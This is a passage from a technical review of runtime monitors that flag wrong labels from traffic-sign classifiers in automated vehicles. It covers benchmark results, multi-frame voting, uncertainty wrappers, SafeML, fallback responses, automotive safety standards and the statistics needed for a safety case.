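Outside-the-Box did better than random on Belgian signs, and ALOOC did better than random in snow but worse in fog, so the claim that the monitors were no better than random does not hold in general. The benchmark tested ODIN at only one threshold, which provides hardly any evidence about the method. It also doesn't show that monitors of these three types can't work on traffic signs, because it tested one example of each, all with the same small classifier.

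### The same group's next monitor

Two years later, in *SENA*, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues introduced their own monitor and changed the scoring. Following Guérin and colleagues, they counted an alarm as correct only if the classifier's label was wrong. They also ruled out using test images to choose thresholds.

SENA compares activations, like Outside-the-Box, but it uses the classifier's mistakes on the training images as well as its successes. For each class, it works as follows:

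1. It collects the activations of the training images that the classifier got right and, separately, of those it got wrong.
2. From the correct ones it keeps the most typical, in a number equal to 10% of the training images.
3. It measures the distances among these typical images, and the distances from them to the misclassified ones.
4. It takes the range in which the two sets of distances overlap, and sets the threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances in that range.

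On the road, SENA computes the average distance from the new image to the typical images of the predicted class and raises an alarm if it exceeds the threshold. For example, if distances among typical images run up to 5 and distances from typical to misclassified images start at 3, the overlap runs from 3 to 5. With a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the threshold is 4.6, so an image at an average distance of 5.2 triggers an alarm.

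None of the 38 experiments used a traffic-sign classifier. German signs served only as unfamiliar images for two classifiers, one trained on everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) and the other on house numbers (SVHN). The table gives the MCC for detecting wrong labels. The last column shows results with CIFAR-100 in place of the signs. CIFAR-100 contains other everyday photographs, so it resembles the training data much more closely.

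| Monitor | Photograph classifier, German signs | House-number classifier, German signs | Photograph classifier, other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-the-Box | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| SENA | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Maximum logit | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Energy | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Outside-the-Box and SENA each scored higher in eight of the sixteen novel-class experiments. Outside-the-Box did best overall on blurred, brightened and otherwise altered images, but Ferreira and colleagues report that both activation monitors raised a great many false alarms on them. This broadly matches the 2021 result, since these monitors are too sensitive.

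Outside-the-Box scored 0.23 in 2021, when the task was to tell one country's signs from another's, and 0.66 in 2023, when the task was to tell road signs from images of things like frogs and lorries. Because the tasks differ, the higher score doesn't show that the method improved on traffic signs. The last column is the fairer comparison, and the score there is 0.41.

The three lowest-ranked monitors were also at a disadvantage because they needed a threshold, and the researchers chose the one with the best MCC on the training images. A classifier makes few mistakes on images it has trained on, and those few may not resemble its mistakes on new ones. Ferreira and colleagues call this tuning method challenging but realistic, though a team with a separate validation set would have no reason to use it.

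SENA might also work poorly on German signs, for a related reason. A sign classifier as accurate as Cheng and colleagues' makes only about eight mistakes on the whole training set, so at least 35 of the 43 classes have none. For a class without mistakes, SENA's threshold is the largest distance between any two typical images. This is lenient because SENA flags a new image only if its average distance to the typical images exceeds that threshold. SENA would therefore lose its main advantage for most signs. It would also need to store some 3,900 activation vectors, or about 1.3 megabytes with 84 neurons, compared with 29 kilobytes for simple boxes.

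### Why scores from different studies cannot be ranked

None of these later comparisons repeats the German–Belgian test. In the closest, a 2024 study by Hashemi and colleagues, the best monitor caught 62.83% of the wrong labels on Chinese signs while withholding 10% of the correct labels on familiar German ones. That study left out every foreign sign that the classifier read correctly, whereas Ferreira and colleagues counted such signs as novel. Even with this difference, the monitor may well be far better than anything in the 2021 benchmark, since a 10% false-alarm rate is much closer to what a car could tolerate than 61%.

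Converting the result to an MCC doesn't help, because the MCC depends on how many of the labels are wrong:

| Share of labels that are wrong | MCC |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.17 |

These three values are for the same monitor at the same threshold. The last is below the 0.23 of Outside-the-Box in 2021, so anyone could make either monitor look better by choosing the mix.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier report an AUROC of 98.96% for maximum softmax probability on their German sign classifier, while the same method has an MCC of 0.34 or 0.24 in the SENA experiments that include German signs. The gap has at least three causes. Signs were the familiar images in the first study but the unfamiliar ones in the second. A badly chosen threshold lowers the MCC but doesn't affect AUROC, which is calculated without one. The first study also counted an alarm as correct when the image was unfamiliar,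 whereas the second counted it as correct when the classifier's label was wrong.

Which of two monitors ranks higher can depend on the training run, even when the images and the measure are the same. Kirchheim and Ortmeier trained their German sign classifier ten times from different random starting points. The energy score's FPR95 averaged 3.58%, with a standard error of 1.80 points, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 6 points between runs. Maximum softmax probability averaged 3.04%, so a comparison using only one trained network could have put either monitor ahead.

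## From a withheld label to what the car does

A monitor checks one image at a time, but a car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches. At 50 km/h, the car covers 13.9 metres a second, so it reaches a sign 40 m away in about 2.9 seconds. A camera that takes ten images a second takes about 29 in that time. One withheld label therefore matters little if the other images give a reliable label. If they don't, the car has to respond in another way before it reaches the sign.

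### Combining the frames

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote over all frames so far. The system that Mishra and colleagues tested on Indian roads weights the votes by softmax confidence, then locks the winning label and changes it only if enough later frames get a different one. Locking stops the label from flickering when a branch half covers a sign and the classifier alternates between two similar classes. But if the label locks too early, it is based on the most distant frames, which show the least detail.

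Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, found that errors on GTSRB's 30-frame series were most common at the start. Their method gives each frame a set of possible labels instead of one. For each class, it counts how many of the training images most similar to the frame belong to a different class. The class's p-value is the share of labelled calibration images with a count at least as high. The set includes every class with a p-value above a limit ε. The car accepts a label only when it is the only one in the set for k frames in a row.

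With ε at 1.7%, the set should miss the correct class about 1.7% of the time. It did so on randomly chosen frames, but on complete series it missed 5.6% of the time. Boursinos and Koutsoukos attribute the gap to dependence between successive frames. The random frames also came from the same series as the training images, which made them easier. Raising k reduced errors for most values of ε but delayed the decision, and with ε below 0.3% the method never reached a decision.

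A monitor could also wait for several high-risk inputs before it gives a warning, as Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*. Suppose a monitor withholds 5% of correct labels and 75% of wrong ones, and the car reacts only to three alarms in a row. If the alarms were independent from frame to frame, the car would react to 0.0125% of three-frame sequences with correct labels and 42% of those with wrong labels. If the alarms come from a faded sign that looks the same in every frame, the rule filters out nothing and only delays the reaction by two frames.

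The longest run of bad frames can matter more than the total number of bad frames. In the car-following simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate for the vehicle ahead beyond about 75% did not further reduce collisions. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. For a sign reader running at ten frames a second, ten withheld labels in a row leave the car without a label for one second, or 14 m at 50 km/h.

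### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues measured how much voting helps on German signs. They divided GTSRB's 1,307 training series into training, calibration and test sets without splitting any series. They then added rain, darkness, haze, dirt, motion blur and other defects in realistic combinations derived from German weather records and street locations. Most defects stayed the same throughout a series, as they would when a car approaches a real sign. Each test used ten successive frames.

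The classifier misread 7.89% of the frames. Majority voting reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average over the ten positions, and to 3.69% at the tenth. Voting explains only part of the lower rate at the tenth position, because single-frame errors also became rarer as the sign grew larger.

If errors were independent, the improvement would be far greater. The vote can be wrong after ten frames only if at least five labels are wrong, and the chance of that would be at most

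Σ C(10, j) · 0.0789ʲ · 0.9211¹⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.055%

The measured 3.69% is 67 times as high. A simple hypothetical model gives a similar result. Suppose 3.5% of signs are so dark or dirty that the classifier misreads them in every frame, and it misreads a random 4.5% of the frames showing other signs. Its error rate per frame is then 7.8%. Voting over ten frames removes almost all the random errors, but the repeated ones remain, so the error rate stays at about 3.5% however many frames the car adds.

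Whether errors repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), a template for safety arguments about perception, gives the example of software that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. The paper treats errors caused by rain as independent, but those caused by the car's reflective surface as recurring in every frame. Errors on a novel sign are like those caused by the reflective surface, because the sign's class is missing from the classifier's list at every distance.

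Even weak correlation matters when errors are rare. If two frames each have an error rate p and their errors have a correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

With ρ = 0.01, this is twice the value for independent errors when p = 1% and 11 times that value when p = 0.1%. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) notes that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare and that developers need test evidence to claim one. Errors on two frames taken a tenth of a second apart by the same camera and read by the same network are probably much more strongly correlated.

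### Uncertainty wrappers

Besides the voted label, the car needs an estimate of how likely that label is to be wrong. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate model that provides this estimate without using the classifier's internal values. It uses a decision tree to sort images by conditions such as rain and darkness into groups with similar error rates. The wrapper calculates an upper limit on each group's error rate from calibration images, and on the road it reports the limit for the current image's group.

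Groß and colleagues added four inputs that describe the series so far. Suppose four frames give the labels 30, 30, 80 and 30, with certainties of 0.70, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.95. The vote is 30, and the inputs are:

- the share of frames that agree with the vote, 3/4
- the number of frames, 4
- the number of different labels, 2
- the summed certainty of the agreeing frames, 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.95 = 2.45

They compared this wrapper with simpler ways to estimate the uncertainty of a voted label. The table's example column is for three frames with uncertainties of 10%, 30% and 20%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from underestimating the error rate.

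| Uncertainty of the voted label | Example | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the latest frame | 20% | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Product of all values | 0.6% | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest value | 10% | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Highest value | 30% | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper with the four series inputs | From the tree | 0.0356 | 0 |

The product would be correct if errors were independent, but it was by far the most overconfident. Taking the highest value was safe but overestimated the risk in most cases. The wrapper did best on both measures. It reached its best score with just the share of agreeing frames and the summed certainty.

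For 65.9% of the cases, the wrapper gave an upper limit of 0.72% on the error rate, with a stated confidence of 99.9%. That confidence is probably too high. The calibration images showed only 392 physical signs, each in 28 artificial settings and ten frames. Even if each sign counted as one independent test and the classifier misread none, the upper limit at 99.9% confidence would be 1.7%. Reaching 0.72% requires about 960 independent tests without an error, so the calculation must count several images of the same sign as independent tests.

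Groß and colleagues also excluded novel signs from the study by keeping all images within the intended scope, and they omitted the part of the wrapper that checks for this. Without that check, the series inputs could make a novel sign look more trustworthy. For example, the classifier might label a Belgian 90 sign as 80 in all ten frames, giving perfect agreement on the wrong label.

### SafeML compares a batch with the training data

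SafeML, a method from researchers at the University of Hull and their partners, assesses a batch of recent images together. It measures the distance between the cumulative distributions of the batch and the training data, which give the share of values at or below each point. One option is the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two curves. Suppose a pixel has brightness values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in training and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the batch. The differences between the sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is their average, 0.25.

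Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, extended the method to images as SafeML II. It works as follows:

1. Before the car drives, the software stores the distribution of each class's training images, pixel by pixel and colour by colour.
2. On the road, it collects a batch, 15 images in their example, and lets the classifier label them.
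3. It measures the distance between the batch and the stored data for the predicted class, and keeps only distances that a resampling test finds statistically significant.
4. It converts the result into a confidence and compares that with a threshold. High confidence means that the car accepts the label. Slightly low confidence means that it collects more images or checks a map or nearby cars. Very low confidence means that it asks the driver, or a remote operator if the car has no steering wheel.

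Aslansefat and colleagues' GTSRB classifier was right on about 98% of the test images. It misread 15 of the 450 images of the 60 km/h sign. They used the distances to estimate the classifier's accuracy on five safety-related classes, and the Wasserstein distance gave the best estimate for three of them. They don't report how many wrong labels the procedure would catch or how many correct ones it would withhold. According to a later SafeML paper, the test compared the misread images as a group with the training data. A car can't form such a group because it has no means of identifying the images it has misread.

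*Keep your Distance*, the later paper by Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), deals with batch size. In a driving simulation, they calculated that 91 samples were enough to detect a difference and added a margin to reach 120, which took four seconds to collect at 30 frames a second. The classifier recognised driving styles, not signs, but four seconds is longer than the 2.9 seconds available from 40 m. They also trained a GTSRB classifier with one class left out. With enough images and a suitable threshold, the distances completely separated the misread images, mostly of the missing class, from the others. This test again compared groups sorted by whether the label was right.

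For a car, the source of the batch matters a great deal. At 30 frames a second, the camera captures 15 frames of one sign in half a second, but those frames are nearly identical. Fifteen different 60 km/h signs would be much better evidence, but the car might need an hour to pass them. SafeML therefore seems better suited to detecting that a car has driven into fog or a new country than to assessing the next stop sign. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that the buffer may make SafeML too slow for sudden changes, and that asking the driver works only if there is enough time.

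### Adding an alarm to a risk estimate

An alarm can be combined with other evidence before the car responds. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain facts by conditional probabilities and updates how likely each one is as evidence arrives. The network is designed for a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one. It takes in the predicted speed limit, a SafeML alarm, the car's speed, the gap to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors. It returns probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to a critical failure of the sign reader. In the critical state, the car falls back to a simpler cruise control.

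Here SafeML compares the red, green and blue values of a single image with those of the training images for the predicted class. It raises an alarm if a p-value is 0.01 or lower. The paper's formula requires a p-value this low for only one colour, but one sentence in its text requires it for all three. The table gives the network's output in three situations. The speed limit shown there is the one the classifier predicted.

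| State | No alarm, speed below limit | Alarm, speed below limit | Alarm, speed above limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully safe | 42.5% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Safe with uncertainty | 13.7% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Warning | 11.7% | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| Elevated risk | 15.1% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| High risk | 12.9% | 21.7% | 22.8% |
| Critical failure of the sign reader | 4.1% | 54.1% | 42.5% |

The alarm raises the odds of the critical state by a factor of 28, even though speed, gap and sensors are normal. However, the three riskiest states have a combined probability of 88% when the car is below the speed limit and 83% when it is above. Speeding shouldn't make the car safer, so the network's probabilities need checking.

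Arshadizadeh and colleagues don't print the conditional probabilities behind these results, but a small invented network can show a complete update. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong, and the monitor raises an alarm for 75% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones. After an alarm, the probability that the label is wrong is

0.02 · 0.75 / (0.02 · 0.75 + 0.98 · 0.05) = 0.015 / 0.064 = 23%

The car then checks the label against its map. Suppose the map matches 95% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones, whether or not there is an alarm. If the map matches the label, the probability that the label is wrong falls to 3%. If it doesn't, that probability rises to 85%. The car could reasonably use the label in the first case and slow down in the second, although the monitor raised the same alarm in both.

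In this example, about three alarms in four concern correct labels. The 2025 study does not report this proportion. Two of the eight alarms in its table were false, but those cases were chosen as illustrations. Its check may also be too sensitive. A single photograph is usually either dark or bright, while the training images of a class include both, so the comparison could find a significant difference for many ordinary signs. Arshadizadeh and colleagues regard the fallback after a false alarm as non-disruptive, which may be true in a platoon but depends on how often false alarms occur.

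### What the car can do in 2.9 seconds

Braking takes up some of the 2.9 seconds. At a deceleration of 3 m/s², the most the EU's speed-assistance rules allow, a car needs 32 m to stop from 50 km/h. If the car has to finish slowing down by the time it reaches the sign, the table gives the time left for deciding.

| Response from 50 km/h | Braking distance | Time left to decide from 40 m |
|---|---|---|
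| Slow to 30 km/h at 3 m/s² | 20.6 m | 1.4 s |
| Stop at 3 m/s² | 32.2 m | 0.6 s |
| Stop at 6 m/s² | 16.1 m | 1.7 s |

A vote over ten frames takes one second at ten frames per second. That leaves enough time to slow to 30 km/h but not to stop gently. If the car brakes lightly during that second, at 2 m/s², it can then stop by braking at 2.6 m/s² instead of the 3.7 m/s² it would need if it had kept its speed.

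Detecting signs earlier would also help. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a system with a range of 200 m, which a car covers in 14 seconds at 50 km/h. At that distance a sign appears a fifth as wide as it does from 40 m, so the car may detect a sign long before it can read it. The system also estimates whether a sign is readable and relevant, which could keep the car from reacting to an unreadable sign meant for another road.

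When the monitor withholds a label, even the type of sign ahead may be unknown. The table compares the options for three possible signs.

| Option | Speed limit | Stop sign | No-entry sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last limit | Safe if the new limit is higher, speeding if it is lower | The car drives into the junction | The car may meet oncoming traffic |
| Use the map | Good for permanent limits, wrong at new road works | Good if the map records who must stop | Good for permanent one-way streets |
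| Take the lower plausible limit | Legal if the real limit is among the candidates, but may hold up traffic | Slowing helps, but the car still has to stop | Slowing helps, but the car still must not enter |
| Wait for a closer view | Costs a second or two at the old speed | Possible until the last safe braking point | Possible until the last safe point to stop or turn away |
| Hand over to the driver | Useful as a message, too slow as a safeguard | Too slow unless the driver is already watching | Too slow unless the driver is already watching |
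| Make a minimal-risk stop | Out of proportion and possibly dangerous | Close to what the sign requires, if the car stops at the line | Reasonable if the car stops before the entrance |

For a speed limit, a sensible order is to wait for a closer view, then check the map, then take the lower plausible limit. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) offers a precise rule for the last step. The paper studies the safe gap between two vehicles, where the uncertain value is the road's grip, but the rule also works for speed limits. The car chooses the highest limit whose chance of being above the true limit is within an acceptable level. Suppose the true limit has a 6% chance of being 30, a 90% chance of being 50 and a 4% chance of being 80. If the acceptable level is 10%, the car drives at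 50. If it is 1%, the car drives at 30.

The acceptable level can also vary with the situation, for example lower outside a school than on an empty main road. But the rule needs trustworthy probabilities, and the true limit may not be among the candidates for a novel sign. A simpler pattern in the same paper replaces any value that is too uncertain with a fixed worst case. This works well for the road's grip, but the worst case for a speed limit might be walking pace, which would be dangerous on a motorway.

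Stop and no-entry signs have no lower value that the car can assume instead. If either is plausible and the map doesn't rule it out, the car should start slowing at once and be ready to stop. A monitor that reports the remaining candidates, such as the label sets of Boursinos and Koutsoukos, is therefore more useful than one that only withholds the label. The car should lower its speed if the set contains 30, 50 and 80, but brake towards the line if it includes "stop". For a novel sign the whole set may be wrong, so the car should still consult the map.

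The response can also depend on how much the classifier's performance has dropped. Vardal and colleagues trained a monitor to choose between normal driving, a limited top speed, and handing over or halting. They applied 25 combinations of haze and blur to images of German speed limit signs and measured the classifier's accuracy on each combination. They labelled the images "normal" if accuracy was above 70% and "hand over or halt" if it was below 40%. The monitor chose the right response for 92% of the test images, compared with 60% for always choosing "normal". Versions of the same photograph were probably in both the training and the test set, so the monitor may do worse on new signs. The accuracy thresholds were only illustrative, and 70% is too low for normal driving because it allows the car to misread nearly three signs in ten.

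### When the car reacts to a correct label

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) treats some perception errors as a matter of comfort because they lead only to unnecessary braking or evasive manoeuvres. But unnecessary braking can be a safety problem if another car is close behind. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and the second is one second, or 13.9 m, behind the first. Its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard. If the first car slows to 30 km/h, the gap shrinks by 8.3 m to 5.6 m. If the first car stops completely, the second needs a gap of 20.8 m to avoid hitting it, so they collide unless the second driver brakes harder.

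Vardal and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms could also lead drivers to ignore the warnings or turn the monitor off. A more sensitive monitor can therefore protect fewer people. In a hypothetical example, one monitor catches 75% of wrong labels, but a third of drivers switch it off, so it catches 50% across all cars. A less sensitive monitor catches 60%, but one driver in twenty switches it off, so it catches 57%.

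Matching the response to the strength of the evidence can reduce the annoyance. A single alarm could prevent the cruise control from raising the speed. Several alarms in a row could slow the car, and only a plausible stop or no-entry sign would justify braking to a halt. Not accelerating is nearly always harmless, but a sudden stop is worthwhile only if it prevents a worse danger.

### Cars with and without a driver

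If the car only assists a driver, withholding a label may do little harm. The dashboard can show that the limit is uncertain, and the driver can read the sign. This works only if the driver is watching the road. A person who has relied on the display for an hour may not notice that it has gone blank, and a warning 40 m before a stop sign leaves less than three seconds to look up, understand and brake. A driver who needed five seconds to take over would need the warning 69 m before the sign, and even further ahead to leave room for braking.

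A driverless car has nobody on board to ask for help. The remote operator that Aslansefat and colleagues suggest could help once the car has stopped, but probably not in the last three seconds before a junction. The car therefore has to respond on its own first, and it needs a safe place to wait if it asks for help. It can also approach more slowly. At 46 km/h instead of 50, a car that detects a sign at 40 m can spend a full second collecting frames and still stop at 3 m/s² before it reaches the sign.

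## Using monitor results in a vehicle safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A monitor's test scores are part of that evidence, but they don't show by themselves that the system is safe. A monitor that catches 95% of wrong labels may be good enough for a dashboard display but too weak for a driverless car. Whether it is good enough depends on how often the car encounters signs it can't read and on what happens after an alarm.

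### What the standards require

Suppose a monitor accepts the label "speed limit 30" for a billboard because a memory error has corrupted the monitor's threshold. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, applies because it covers "malfunctioning behaviour" in electrical and electronic systems (ISO, 2018). If the monitor worked as built and accepted the label because the billboard looked too much like a sign, there is no fault, and ISO 21448 applies instead. The team has to cover both cases.

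According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 of ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires monitoring in the field to check the estimate of that risk and to find new risks as the world changes. A sign monitor can reduce the risk, and its alarms provide field data.

ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO (2024) published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers wrong outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, and describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. A monitor that is itself a trained network is presumably an AI element too, and would then need its own argument. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft includes threshold design, architectural measures and data. ISO marked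 ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, so its details may change.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually known as UL 4600, covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that operate without human supervision. The current third edition would apply to a driverless shuttle but not to a car whose driver must watch the road. UL states that the standard defines neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk, so a team has to work out for itself whether a 1% miss rate is good enough.

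AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components, gives the team a procedure for building a safety case. The team starts with the system's safety requirements, derives requirements for the component from them, and collects evidence on data, training, verification and deployment. Vardal and colleagues use AMLAS to produce a classifier together with its safety case and monitors to detect changes that would invalidate the case.

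Deriving the monitor's requirement from the safety goal is the hard part. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a factory robot must not hit a person, and engineers can turn that goal into a comparison of the robot's braking distance with a laser's distance reading. They cannot translate "Obey every stop sign" into pixel values in the same way, so the requirement for a sign monitor has to be statistical.

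These standards are not laws, but fully automated vehicles in the European Union need type approval under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system and reporting on vehicles in service. The speed-assistance regulation sets pass marks for the displayed speed limit but does not set any for a monitor.

### Where OOD detection enters the life cycle

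In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review how OOD detection is used from the first specification to the years after launch. They use traffic signs to distinguish three gaps. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may not learn it from a handful of training images. A network can also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers set up the training. The driver would notice the same wrong label in all three cases, but the first gap calls for keeping the car within its domain, the second for more images, and the third for different training.

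The uses they identify differ by stage:

- **Specification.** The team defines the limits of the domain, such as the heaviest rain, and writes a measurable requirement for the detector. "At most X% false alarms at a detection rate of Y%" is a requirement, while "a robust detector" isn't.
- **Data.** OOD methods can find gaps, wrong labels and stray images in the training set before anyone trains a network on it.
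- **Training and verification.** They can show where the network performs poorly, and the results can be part of the criteria for releasing the software.
- **Operation.** They can flag single strange images, slow changes in the surroundings and entirely new situations.

Hodge and colleagues also warn that some researchers treat a detector's recall or accuracy as a measure of safety. A component that works 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the other 1%. Not every unfamiliar input is dangerous, but a safety case built for a stated domain gives no guarantee outside it. Methods tuned to notice small differences in meaning, such as a 90 sign among 80 signs, can also fail under slight noise.

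Few of the papers covered in the review report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case, which is the one that matters when a car has less than three seconds before it reaches a sign. The review also found little work that verifies OOD detectors in safety-critical settings. It includes no experiments of its own, so a team can use it to identify where a method could help, but can't cite it as evidence that the method does help there.

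### An argument for one hazard

The numbers in this example are invented. A driverless car has a classifier whose classes don't include every sign that orders a driver to stop or keep out. On the car's routes, one sign in 10,000 gives such an order but belongs to none of the classes. The safety analysis allows the car to ignore at most one of these per million signs of any kind, which is 1% of them.

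| Claim | Evidence | Objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is that the car uses a wrong label and drives past an unknown stopping sign. | An analysis that follows the label from the camera to the brakes | The car can also drive past because the detector missed the sign or the map was wrong. | A separate argument for each of these causes |
| Ignoring 1% of these signs is acceptable. | A survey of the routes, which found one such sign in 10,000 | Near a border the share may be one in 1,000, which makes the hazard ten times as frequent. | Counts for each route, a cautious upper estimate, and new counts after launch |
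| The monitor withholds at least 99% of the wrong labels on these signs. | It caught all of 300 independent signs. | A monitor that withholds every label would also pass. | The false-alarm rate on ordinary signs at the same threshold |
| The 300 signs are like those the car will meet. | Photographs of real signs, taken with the car's camera in several regions and kinds of weather | The team collected the signs it could think of. | Signs collected by outsiders, with some kinds kept secret until the final test |
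| The car stops safely when it has no label. | Tests on a closed track | The alarm may come too late, or another car may be close behind. | Tests of the whole chain from sign to standstill, including late alarms and following traffic |

The fourth claim needs extra care if the monitor uses a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on huge collections of images. Hodge and colleagues note that such a model may have been trained on the supposedly unknown inputs. Belgian signs would then poorly represent a sign that a ministry introduces next year.

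Fallback failures, which the last claim covers, can invalidate the third claim. If the monitor misses 1% of these signs and the fallback fails for 5% of those the monitor catches, the car fails to respond to 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 5.95% of them, or about six per million signs instead of one. It would be better to apply the 1% limit to the whole chain.

A safety argument for unknown signs does not cover errors on known ones. Suppose one sign in 100 is a known stopping sign and the classifier misreads one in 1,000 of these, which gives ten errors per million signs. If the monitor detects half of them, about what the best clustered monitor achieved on familiar German signs, five remain undetected. That is five times the allowance for unknown signs. Voting over several frames and checking against the map might reduce this number, but the safety case would have to show that they do.

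### What 300 signs can show

If a monitor misses a share p of unknown signs, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A monitor with a miss rate of 1% or more would therefore have less than one chance in 20 of a perfect result, so a perfect result supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. The general limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

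One missed sign among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To support a 1% limit, the team needs 473 signs if the monitor misses one and 628 if it misses two. The team should choose the number of signs before the test. If engineers correct the monitor after a miss and repeat the test on the same signs, a perfect score no longer supports the claim, because they have tuned the monitor to those signs.

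The formula uses the number of physical signs rather than images because the monitor often catches either all frames of a sign or none. The table covers the case where the monitor caught every sign. In the first and third rows, the unknown sign is a class that the team left out of the German training data.

| Test material | Independent signs | Limit if every image counted | Limit by sign |
|---|---|---|---|
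| 210 images of the 20 km/h limit | 7 | 1.4% | 35% |
| 300 frames, 30 of each sign | 10 | 0.99% | 26% |
| 2,250 images of the 50 km/h limit | 75 | 0.13% | 3.9% |
| One image each of 300 signs | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| One image each of 3,000 signs | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The 50 km/h limit is among the best-represented signs in GTSRB, but leaving it out provides only a quarter of the signs needed. Leaving out ten classes of average size would provide about 300 signs, and the result would support a claim about the average over those ten designs. It would be much weaker evidence about the next new design the car encounters, because a monitor tends to fail on a whole design at once. For estimating the share of new designs the monitor would miss, the test has only ten trials, and the upper bound on that share is back at 26%.

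Published monitors are far from passing. The best clustered monitor would miss about 110 of 300 wrong labels at the detection rate it achieved on Chinese signs.

### When classifier and monitor fail together

If a classifier misreads 1% of signs and a monitor misses 10% of wrong labels, it is tempting to conclude that 0.1% of signs lead to an accepted wrong label. The multiplication is valid only if the 10% refers to this classifier's own errors on the same signs:

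P(wrong and accepted) = P(wrong) · P(accepted | wrong)

It fails if the second number comes from a different test, such as one using photographs of animals or ordinary signs that the team has given wrong labels. In an invented example, 2% of signs are look-alikes, such as dirty 30 signs that resemble an 80.

| | Ordinary signs | Look-alikes | All signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of signs | 98% | 2% | 100% |
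| Classifier gives a wrong label | 0.2% | 30% | 0.80% |
| Monitor would accept a wrong label | 5% | 80% | 6.5% |
| Wrong label and accepted | 0.01% | 24% | 0.49% |

Multiplying the classifier's overall error rate (0.80%) by the monitor's overall miss rate (6.5%) gives an estimated 0.052% of signs with an undetected wrong label. The true rate is 0.49%, more than nine times as high. The 6.5% miss rate applies to wrong labels spread evenly over all signs. The monitor misses 62% of the classifier's actual errors because most of them are on signs that look alike.

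If c and m are the classifier's error rate and the monitor's miss rate for each kind of sign, the exact relation is

average of (c · m) = (average of c) · (average of m) + covariance of c and m

The covariance is positive when both components do badly on the same signs. Shared training data can easily cause this. If someone labelled a few 80 signs as 50 in the training set, the classifier may learn the mistake, and the monitor may store the resulting activations as normal for a 50 sign. A monitor that uses the network's features also can't detect differences that the network never learned to represent.

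The covariance can also be negative. A good novelty detector may do best on the signs that are missing from the training data, and the simple product would then be too pessimistic. The team can't know whether the covariance is positive or negative without testing both components on the same signs.

A separate monitor can still fail on the same inputs as the classifier. Hodge and colleagues divide OOD detectors into "filters", which are part of the classifier, and "wrappers", which put a second algorithm around it, and they say that wrappers make independent predictions. But if the classifier and the monitor were trained on the same 39,209 German images, they may share the same gaps. A map, a different sensor or a monitor trained on other data is more likely to fail independently of the classifier, but that independence still needs to be measured.

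The safest figure to use is the fraction of signs in a random real-world sample that were mislabeled and accepted by the monitor, because it doesn't require multiplying separate rates. About 3,000 signs without such an error are needed to support a rate below 0.1%, and about 3 million to support a rate below one per million. A car that passes 100 signs an hour would need 30,000 hours to encounter 3 million. For targets that strict, a team has little choice but to collect rare signs deliberately and combine separate rates, and it then has to justify each rate.

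### Signs that never reach the classifier

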